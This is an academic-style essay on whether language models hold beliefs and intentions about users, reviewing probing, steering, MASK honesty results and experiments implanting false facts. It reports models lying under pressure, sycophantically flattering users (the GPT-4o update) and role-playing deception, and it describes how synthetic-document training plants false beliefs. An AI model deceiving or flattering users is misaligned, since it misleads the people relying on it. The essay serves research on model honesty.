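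In the best-known early success, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever showing it a board. Probes could still read the state of each square from the model's activations, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the results depended heavily on how researchers classified the squares. Simple probes worked much better when they classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Othello-GPT is also an easy case, because its internal board has only one use, predicting legal moves.

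### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses these marks to generate text. They count a representation as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires that a probe's readings be mostly true on subjects we would expect the model to know about. Herrmann and Levinstein want a model's true beliefs to help explain its success, and a state that was usually wrong couldn't do that. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were impressively good at telling true sentences from false ones, using datasets that contained no negations. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common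 facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

A representation is coherent if it marks related sentences consistently. A model that treats "Paris is in France" as true should treat "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough by itself either, because a probe could pass the test by tracking something else that is roughly coherent, such as what most Westerners believe.

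Uniformity means that the model marks truth the same way whatever the subject, so a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require this partly for our convenience. A model that marked truth differently in every domain might still track it, but we couldn't identify those marks in a domain where we didn't already know the answers. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Friedman and Duede report later work that found two directions, one that marks truth in general and another whose meaning depends on whether the sentence is negative.

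The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining, that he doesn't want to get wet, and that he can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers then make it mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper. If it recommended the apple, they would have more reason to think they had only damaged the model. Use is hard to test because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a deceiver benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but the two will say different things.

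A test of whether a model uses a state should therefore change the model's goals, as in Papineau's criterion for decoupling, but researchers often test for much less. For example, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, altered the internal states that seemed to mark truth, and checked whether its answers got worse. A state could pass this test even if its only effect was to make the model answer "true" or "false".

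Uniformity concerns how many subjects a representation covers, and decoupling concerns how many things the model can do with it. A model could mark truths about cities, numbers and users in the same way but use the marks only to answer quizzes, so its representation of truth would be uniform but not decoupled. A state that represented only whether this user wants a reference would not be uniform, but it would be decoupled if it could affect his letter, the model's forecast of his next message and its advice to his employer.

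Researchers looking for a model's belief about the user could look for a general mark of truth, which the model might apply to the sentence "this user wants to keep a reference", or for a specific state that represents users who want one. A general mark would help separate belief from fiction, because the model could represent that Tom, the clerk in the user's story, needs a reference without marking that as true.

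In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested for the general mark using all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the model's main stream of activations and on individual attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did |
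| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data gave directions for truth that were consistent across domains |

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard accounts of belief, such as a minimal functionalism that identifies a mental state by its causal role.

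This is the best evidence so far that something in these models behaves like a general mark for truth. The result for use is especially helpful because Goldstein and Levinstein found the earlier evidence on it unclear. The result for uniformity is a little weaker than it looks, since training a probe on many domains favours whatever they have in common. Still, the probe couldn't have found a consistent direction if none existed. But a model could meet all four criteria for facts about cities and have no beliefs about what a particular user wants.

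### A birdhouse and two intentions

The experiment closest to the resignation letter case is in *They Infer What You Meant*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Kwon, 2026). Kwon asked why language models often critique things that people only wanted to share.

Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Just before those words, the sender either said that he didn't usually share what he made but was proud of this, or asked for blunt criticism. Kwon recorded the model's activations just before it would have replied, so the last words it had processed were the same for both messages. Kwon worded each intention in eight ways and always tested the probe on a pair of wordings that wasn't in its training data.

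In Qwen2.5-3B, the best probe's accuracy at identifying the intention rose from 74% at layer 6 to 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When Kwon deliberately let the wording give away the answer, a probe was perfect from the earliest layer tested. The gradual rise in the main experiment therefore suggests that the model works out the intention as it processes the message.

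Several controls make simpler explanations less likely. The request for criticism was an instruction and the proud message wasn't, so the probe might have been detecting instructions. Kwon wrote a version in which the proud sender also gave an instruction, asking the model to just celebrate with him. Probes still scored 90–100% in four models, compared with 69% for word counts. In another version the sender never mentioned what he wanted, and said only, for example, that the object was a birthday present for his mother or that it was going in his portfolio. Probes scored 87–95% across six models, compared with 65% for word counts. This version is closer to the resignation letter, where the user never mentions a reference.

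But Qwen2.5-3B often failed to act on the intention. When the sender wanted only recognition, it gave only recognition in 65% of its replies and offered feedback in the rest. Kwon then steered the model towards the "recognition" intention, which raised the figure to 82% with moderate steering and 98% with stronger steering. Three people who rated a sample of the replies, without knowing which came from the steered model, found a similar rise from 71% to 100%. An explicit instruction worked nearly as well as the stronger steering (93%), but telling the model to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45%.

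All six models represented the intention equally well by this measure, but only three had a clear gap between representing it and acting on it. The table shows how often each model honoured a wish for recognition.

| Model | Without steering | With steering | Clear gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% | No |
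| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% | No |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% | No |

The steering result doesn't quite show that the models have the intention the probe detects and fail to use it. Kwon first tried to steer with the difference between the average activations for the two intentions at layer 24, where the probe did best. This didn't work, and steering more strongly tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon then searched through the layers and found that steering worked with the direction a classifier used to separate the two intentions at layer 30. The direction that changes behaviour therefore differs from the probe's best direction, and Kwon describes it only as "closely tied to" the representation. The choice of direction probably matters, because none of 48 random directions of the same strength had as large an effect in either of the two models where Kwon tried them.

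Steering also reduced feedback that senders had asked for. The share of replies that gave requested feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in the Llama model. Steering may have made the models treat every sender as wanting praise, or it may have just suppressed feedback. Kwon argues for the first explanation, noting that the steered direction is almost at right angles to the direction that best separates replies with feedback from replies without it. I don't find this decisive, because two directions can be at right angles in one layer and still affect the same behaviour later. A better test would be to ask the steered model how the blunt sender would react to a list of flaws. If it predicted that he would be hurt, the steering would have changed more than the model's tendency to give feedback.

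Kwon also reports a failure. When senders implied that they wanted either sympathy or practical help, probes could detect which they wanted fairly well (71–86%), but steering along random directions changed the models' behaviour as much as steering along the learned one. The study has other limits. All the models are small by 2026 standards, Kwon wrote the messages, and steering's effect on Qwen2.5-3B faded in longer replies.

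### An intention that the model doesn't use

Kwon's description of the intention as "discarded" is probably too strong. Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback in about 35% of its replies to people who wanted recognition, while the models gave it to 63–80% of the people who asked for it. So something correlated with the intention already affects the models' replies, though not reliably enough.

Suppose, in a more extreme case, that a probe could always detect that the retiring engineer didn't want to thank anybody, but the assistant thanked her employer in every draft. People also fail to act on their beliefs. A teacher may know that a child only wants praise for a story and still correct the spelling out of habit. We say that she knows it because her knowledge shows up in other ways, such as when she apologises afterwards or warns a colleague not to do the same. If the assistant predicted that the engineer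 would delete the thanks, or told the engineer's daughter that her mother was leaving angry, we could say that it also had the belief, but that its habit of writing polite letters had overridden it.

If the state didn't affect anything else, it wouldn't be a belief by any of the standards these philosophers propose. Herrmann and Levinstein require that the model tend to use the representation. Even Yetman's conditions for representation, which are meant to be weaker than conditions for belief, require a state to play a causal role in behaviour. The state wouldn't count as a belief just because researchers could connect it to behaviour by steering. In the same way, the user would change his plans if he read the contract in his drawer at home, but until he does he will go on believing that his notice period is four weeks.

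### One state with several uses

The most useful evidence for a belief would be a single state that affects several kinds of behaviour. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides a modest example, using probes to detect whether a model internally treats its own answer as correct. Models tended to stand by answers they treated as correct and retract answers they treated as incorrect, even when that internal assessment was wrong. Steering them to treat an answer as incorrect made them more likely to retract it and to check it further.

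The state therefore has at least two effects, though both are ways of dealing with a doubtful answer. Perhaps more importantly, the models' behaviour followed the state even when the state was wrong, as we would expect if the state is a representation.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* examines how language models keep track of a character's false belief. It found that three models seem to store a value, such as a colour, in the same internal "slot" whether the question is about what the character believes or what is true. When the researcher replaced the part of the activations that carried the answer to one kind of question with the corresponding part from the other kind, the models' answers moved 87–95% of the way to the inserted value. A separate mechanism, the "router", selects whether the model uses the character's version or the real one.

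A slot like this is not tied to one question, so it is a small step towards decoupling. But its content alone isn't a belief about the character, because "blue" could be either the cup's actual colour or the colour he thinks it is, so the slot has to work together with the router. If models handle users and fictional characters similarly, the assistant might use the same machinery to represent Tom's need for a reference and the user's need, and the router would have to distinguish them.

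None of these experiments tests how a state about what a user wants combines with different goals. Researchers could test this with the resignation letter by finding the direction for "wants to keep a reference" while the model drafts letters, then reversing it during that task and others. If the model has a belief about what the user wants, the letter, the forecast of his next message and the advice to his employer should all change to what they would be for the user who is emigrating. If they did, and random directions didn't have the same effects, separate habits would be a poor explanation.

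### Planning a rhyme

The evidence about intention concerns much smaller aims than helping a user. To write a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a rhyme, which is easier if it chooses the word before starting the line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the processing inside a Claude model as it wrote couplets and found that features for possible rhyming words were active before the second line began. When they suppressed one of these features, the model wrote a line that led to a different word.

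Friedman and Duede discuss the philosopher Williams's assessment of this evidence. Williams compares features like these with the marks of intention that Bratman describes, and also considers "function vectors", patterns of activation that represent a task. For example, if a prompt lists several words, each followed by its opposite, researchers can extract a pattern from some of the attention heads and use it to get the model to produce opposites.

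Williams thinks that, like intentions, both kinds of state plausibly have the function of bringing something about, can have abstract content, and can concern something at least ten tokens ahead. He is less sure that they involve commitment or belong to a wider system of plans. For example, after a model has selected "hat" as its rhyme, "cat" may still influence the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions at all, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

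Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B. Someone who plans to drive to a wedding may choose a route that passes a railway station in case the car breaks down, but she has still settled on driving. This is a fair point, but it needs a further test. If "cat" is a fallback, the model should switch to it when something rules out "hat", and otherwise finish the line with "hat". If the two words are just competing, small changes in the prompt should affect which one the model writes.

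Planning to end a line with "hat" is very different from intending to help someone. The assistant could choose "grateful" as the last word of the user's resignation letter ten tokens in advance without having any aim that involves him. To show that it intends to help him, researchers would need to find an internal state that represents the result he needs and keeps guiding the assistant's questions and revisions throughout the conversation.

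### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede think it is a mistake to begin by looking inside the model. They argue that probes can't rule out important alternatives to belief, and they use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance can vary with what is at stake, but belief should stay the same across contexts and respond only to evidence. The assistant might likewise accept, without believing, that the user needs a reference, because writing a polite letter is the safer choice. This state could meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, since it could be accurate, fairly coherent, present across many subjects and active in producing text.

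Friedman and Duede support their argument with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when another fish comes near, and scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that whole-body signals were mainly a form of communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede expect research on language models to follow the same pattern, so they want researchers to observe what models do across many kinds of conversation before looking for the mechanisms.

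Their objection is convincing against a probe used alone, but less so against probes combined with well-chosen changes of context, which can help distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose researchers keep all the evidence about the user the same but tell the assistant that an impolite letter would be a disaster. If the internal state shifts towards "he needs a reference", it is behaving like an acceptance. If the state stays the same and only the letter changes, it is behaving like a belief. The letter would become more polite in both cases, so reading the letters alone would not distinguish them.

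Friedman and Duede could welcome this experiment, since they don't want to abandon research on internal mechanisms. But it shows that behavioural evidence sometimes needs to be supplemented with internal evidence. Block's table of stored conversations would pass any behavioural test that its programmers had anticipated, and we would have to look inside it to find out that it was only retrieving stored replies.

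### Whether the states are about users or about raters

Someone could also accept that models have internal representations but question what they represent. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what training or evolution selected it to track. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that pretraining selects states for tracking which words occur together. On this account, fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of a model's answers. If this is right, the state that our probe reads may represent what raters think people like this user want, rather than what he wants.

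Cojocariu (2026) makes a similar objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* by comparing a language model with a frog. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so evolution selected its visual system directly for finding flies. Training instead preserves a language model's states if human raters like the results. Cojocariu concludes that any connection those states have with the world derives from the raters' own connection with it.

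Coelho Mollo and Millière give the main reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), where they argue that rewarding accurate answers selects for internal states that track the facts. They think pretraining can do this too, much as training on moves gave Othello-GPT an internal representation of the board. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) adds that people are also commonly connected to the world through other people's words, as most of us know about Robespierre only from what others have written.

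Raters can reward only what they think is accurate. If they all share a mistake, training will favour the mistake. When they are right, a state that tracks the facts and one that tracks their opinions will lead to the same ratings, so a model's training history may not determine which of the two it has.

Raters' opinions are sometimes a better guide to a user's intentions than to other facts. If the user who asked for the letter also rates it, his opinion of whether it suits him is good evidence of what he wants. But many raters judge conversations that other people wrote, and even the user normally rates the letter before his employer has read it. Training could therefore select a state that represents what would please someone reading the reply, rather than what the user is trying to achieve. The two differ if, for example, the user enjoys an insulting draft that would lose him his reference.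 Researchers could find cases where the two conflict and check which one the state represents.

Not everyone thinks a state's history determines what it represents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) suggests that a state could represent part of the world because its structure matches that part and the model exploits the match to succeed at a task. A match that the model doesn't exploit wouldn't count. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) also looks for a way to determine what a model's states represent without appealing to their history. On theories like these, what a state represents depends on how the assistant uses it now, so the experiment with the reversed direction would provide evidence about both what the state represents and whether it is decoupled.

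Even *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* leaves open that language models understand some things, because it argues that a system can understand something without having states directed at the world. But understanding how people usually feel about references is different from believing that this user wants one, which requires a state directed at him.

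## Experiments and incidents in which the truth and the user's wishes conflict

People usually want true answers, so a model's replies are normally the same whether they come from a state that tracks the facts or one that tracks what people want to hear. Suppose a user hopes that four weeks' notice is enough and asks the assistant whether it is. If his contract required four weeks, the assistant would say yes whether it was reporting a belief or guessing what he wanted to hear. But the contract requires eight, so a state that tracks the facts would lead the assistant to say no, while one that tracks his wishes would still lead it to say yes.

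The table compares three assistants that have read the contract. One only predicts what the person asking would like to hear. The other two believe that he must give eight weeks, but one wants to inform him and the other wants to please him.

| Situation | Only predicts wishes | Believes eight, wants to inform | Believes eight, wants to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks if four weeks is enough | Yes | No, eight | Yes |
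| A payroll clerk with no stake in it asks how long his notice is | No particular answer | Eight weeks | Eight weeks |
| His employer asks it to book a replacement's first day | No particular date | 29 July | 29 July |

A false "yes" to the user is weak evidence for or against beliefs, because an assistant that believes the answer is "no" and one that has no belief about it could both say "yes" to please the user. Telling them apart requires asking the question again without pressure to agree, or giving the assistant a task that depends on the answer.

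### Sycophancy in a released model

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, its standard tests and a small trial with users had gone well. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

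This is good evidence that training on approval can produce a model that seeks approval, but much weaker evidence about whether the model has beliefs. When the model praised a user's hopeless business plan, the user saw only the first row of the table, so he couldn't tell whether the model had registered that the plan was hopeless.

Some developers now publish sycophancy rates for new models, and the rates haven't always improved. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that xAI's measure of how often its model agrees with users who are clearly wrong rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the thinking version of Grok 4.1. xAI now publishes as SpaceXAI, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a rate of 0.04% on an internal test that pairs a question with misleading information from the user. The tests may well differ, so the figures don't show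 how large the improvement is. Anthropic also reports markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6.

A model that almost never gives in to a confident, mistaken user is not just telling that user what they want to hear. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a second language model during training to judge how severe undesirable behaviour is, and lowering the reward accordingly. The trained model could have learned to give whatever answers this judge rates well. But if a judge penalises agreement with wrong answers, it is hard to avoid the penalty without some way of telling which answers are wrong.

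### Asking again without the pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests the first two rows of the table with 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and includes a human-written scenario that gives the model a reason to say something false. In separate conversations, Ren and colleagues ask the model plain questions about the same fact. They treat its answer there as its belief, and count a lie whenever the model contradicts that answer under pressure.

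The researchers count a model's plain answer as a belief only if the model answers the same question consistently three times and, for a yes-or-no statement, also answers two related questions in a way that fits. If it fails, they conclude that it has no belief about the question and therefore can't lie about it. Larger models passed these checks more often. Another language model reads the replies and records the position taken in each one. People who labelled a sample of 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time.

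This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that believes the poverty rate was 3%, and says so under pressure, counts as honest but inaccurate. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Grok 2 on 63%.

Several later models do much better. The best honesty score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, is 96.28 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode scores 95.33, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 60.07. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 95.4%. But progress has been uneven. xAI says in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that training for honesty reduced deception, yet The Decoder reports that the thinking version's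 deception rate on MASK was 0.49, up from 0.43 for Grok 4.

The honesty score is easy to misread because it counts every reply that isn't a lie. Suppose a model is honest on 40 of 100 examples, lies on 30, and either dodges the question or has no settled belief on the other 30. Its honesty score is 70, but it lied in 30 of the 70 cases where it had a belief and took a position, or 43%. Scale AI's *MASK*, an earlier version of the leaderboard page, reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25–35% of replies across models, and notes that unclear beliefs raise a model's score. In a comment under the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers defends counting a model that always evades as one that never lies, but concedes that some evasions are lies of omission, which the test doesn't measure.

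Comparing a model's answer under pressure with its plain answer also does not measure false confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If the assistant tells the user "eight weeks, definitely" when it has only half understood the contract, its two answers may still agree.

The models that did badly on MASK are in one way more useful for the question of belief than those that did well. GPT-4o consistently gave one answer to plain questions and another under pressure, which showed that it could have information without that information determining its reply. Sterelny's detection systems cannot separate registering something from responding to it in this way. A model that gives the true answer every time may also be able to separate them, but its MASK results would not show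 this.

A lie also requires an intention to mislead, and MASK offers much less evidence of that. Ren and colleagues say they build this intention into the scenarios and don't check for it separately. They looked for signs of motive by asking models to choose between honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet with its cash, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that put more value on the honest outcomes tended to lie less. That is what one would expect if lying depends on what a model wants as well as what it believes, but a correlation across models can't show that any particular model was trying to deceive anyone.

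### Implanting a false fact

Most of what a model says about baking or physics is both true and what people expect to hear, so it is hard to tell why the model says it. Researchers can get around this by giving the model a false belief they have chosen and testing how much it affects what else the model says. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 false facts. Some were events set after the model's training data ended, and some were earlier events that could have happened but didn't. Others were plausible technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were absurd to anyone with basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

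They compared three ways of implanting a fact, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was to assert it in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of twenty versions. The second was to edit selected weights directly. For the third, they had a language model write tens of thousands of documents set in a world where the fact was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained the model further on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

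One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use this fact in other tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The last task doesn't refer to cakes or temperatures, but the false fact could affect the estimate because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models with the false fact in their instructions and models trained on the documents both used it widely in tasks like these, except in some cases where the fact was absurd. Direct editing mostly failed to make models do this.

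The two successful methods gave different results when the model was challenged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In another, a second language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth. Models that had only received the false claim in their instructions often dropped it, while the trained models mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting the models reason for longer made hardly any difference. In one case a trained model (Qwen3-32B this time) considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice, and still answered 450°F.

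In the debate, the wanted reply was clearly a retraction, so the trained models weren't just agreeing with whoever was talking to them. It is less clear whether their persistence is evidence of belief, since a belief should change in response to good evidence. But a few turns of argument are weak evidence compared with 40,000 documents, and a person who had read that many textbooks agreeing on 450°F probably wouldn't change their mind either.

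Training on absurd facts produced stranger behaviour. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage stating it. An observer who attributed to the model a belief in either the false law or the correct one would predict only one of these tasks correctly. By interpretationist standards, the model doesn't clearly believe either law.

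Slocum and colleagues also used probes to test whether the models internally represented the facts as true. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. This held both for the trained models and for models that were only given the facts in their instructions, although the latter often abandoned them when challenged. The probe may therefore be detecting what a model is treating as true for now, which is closer to Bratman's acceptance than to belief.

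They then made the task easier by training the probe specifically to tell false implanted facts from true ones in a smaller Llama model. The probe detected most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. These included all the events after the model's training data ended and three of the five earlier events. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios, so the model may store some implanted facts a little like suppositions. It also used signs of how unusual a text was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do. Slocum and colleagues point out that such a difference needn't mean that the model disbelieves the fact.

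These results complicate the case that the assistant has beliefs about users. Almost everything it knows about the man who is resigning comes from the conversation, as the instructions did in this experiment, and none of it comes from 40,000 documents. Its beliefs about him might therefore spread easily to related tasks but collapse when somebody objects. The comparison isn't exact, because nothing in the assistant's training contradicts the claim that he needs a reference, whereas many recipes contradict 450°F. The assistant should also give up that belief fairly easily if he objects himself, since he knows best what he wants. A better test would be to have his manager insist, without offering evidence, that the man doesn't care about a reference.

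### Whether the plain answer is another attempt to please

The payroll clerk in the table doesn't mind how long the user's notice period is, but she does want the right answer. An assistant that only predicted wishes might say "eight weeks" because that would satisfy her. By the same reasoning, the plain questions in MASK might reveal only what a model expects a curious person to want. What Ren and colleagues call a lie would then be two good guesses about what different audiences want, neither of them based on a belief.

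However, an assistant could know that the clerk wants the figure in the contract without knowing that the figure is eight. To satisfy her, it has to use the contract. The objection can therefore explain the plain answer only if the assistant has a state that tracks the notice period as well as one that tracks what she wants. Once the objector grants that, the remaining dispute is whether the state tracking the notice period does enough to be a belief.

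People also adjust what they say to suit their listeners. A witness may tell the court the truth only because the judge wants to hear it, and would have told the defendant's mother something else. That doesn't show that she has no belief about what she saw.

A more careful objector would say that the state tracks what curious people will accept, which isn't always what is true. The clerk would presumably accept any figure that sounded plausible. The plain answers in MASK can't rule this out, because the accepted answer to most of its questions is also the true one. The cake experiment is some evidence against this objection, because the model distinguished the common advice from the temperature it settled on. The objector can reply that the documents had taught the model what experts in their imaginary world would accept.

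The tasks in the table's last row are harder to explain this way. Someone who asks what bakeries spend on maintenance has no wish about oven temperatures and cannot tell whether the model has assumed 350°F or 450°F. If the assumed temperature affects the estimate, the oven code and the safety rules, the objector has to suppose that the model guesses separately in each case what would satisfy the reader. A single state that represents the temperature is a simpler explanation.

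Researchers could test the objection more directly by varying who asks. The user hopes for a notice period of four weeks, his manager hopes for eight, and the clerk doesn't care. Each could ask the same question about the same contract while a probe reads the notice period the model represents. If the reading changes with the hopes of the person asking, the objector is right. If it stays at eight while the reply to the user changes to four, the model is tracking the contract separately from what people want to hear. Reversing the state the probe reads should then also change the date on which the model books the replacement.

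Ren and colleagues also checked their labels by asking the model itself. After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, they tried to take it out of its role and asked whether its last answer had been true. Its reports matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or lied. This supports the labels, but it is poor evidence against the objection, because asking such a question tends to encourage a confession. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that a model that is maintaining a lie might also lie when questioned about it. Researchers then have to infer what it believes from other conversations, and can't be sure that it believes the same thing in this one.

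### Playing a part

Smith and colleagues are more worried about role-play. In one MASK example, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and that there has been an incident nobody else knows about. The President arrives and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and described itself snapping to attention and keeping its adrenaline from showing on its face. This is a lie under MASK's rules, but it reads like a scene from a thriller, and an author isn't lying when they write a character who lies.

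To find out how seriously models take such scenarios, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see these instructions in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them much less plausible than instructions that real users had written. When asked to guess the writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety researcher or an engineer. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the model suspicious, but the stage directions appeared without any prompt to doubt the scene.

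How much this matters depends on where the disputed fact comes from. Scale AI reports that in 27% of the private examples, the scenario itself supplies the fact, as it does with the documents. These cases contain no plain questions, since the model has just read the answer. At most, it believes that there was a breach in the story, much as it might represent that Tom the clerk needs a reference. In another 20.6%, the fact is widely documented and the model learned it in training. An actor who says on stage that the earth is flat still believes that it is round, so a model playing a part in these examples can still show a difference between what it says and what it believes, even though it isn't lying.

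Some developers now try to account for role-play. SpaceXAI uses a corrected version of MASK that doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a part and is aware of it. On this version, Grok 4.6 was dishonest in 1.90% of cases and Grok 4.5 in 0.67%. These figures can't be compared with ordinary MASK scores. The correction is sensible, but anyone applying it must first decide whether the model is aware of playing a part, which is a judgement about what the model believes.

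Instructions can also change what a model believes, in which case contradicting its earlier answer is not a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini maintained this under questioning and was very hard to dissuade, although strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. They considered whether it was only obeying its instructions, but it didn't persist in the same way when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen or gave it a far-fetched character to play. And when they told models in the MASK scenarios that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to being Gemini. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen instruction may have changed the model's belief about itself, and that plausible instructions may do this more than implausible ones. Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and left out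 scenarios that present the model with new evidence.

Even if a reply is neither a performance nor an honest mistake, the model may or may not give it *because* of what the listener will then believe. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

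The same test would work on a sycophantic assistant. Suppose a user's contract requires eight weeks' notice, but the assistant tells him that four is plenty. He replies that flattery has misled him before and that he will check the contract himself tonight. An assistant with a trained habit of agreeing may well repeat that four weeks is plenty. An assistant that wanted his approval, and had some idea of how he would feel tomorrow, would tell him that the contract requires eight.
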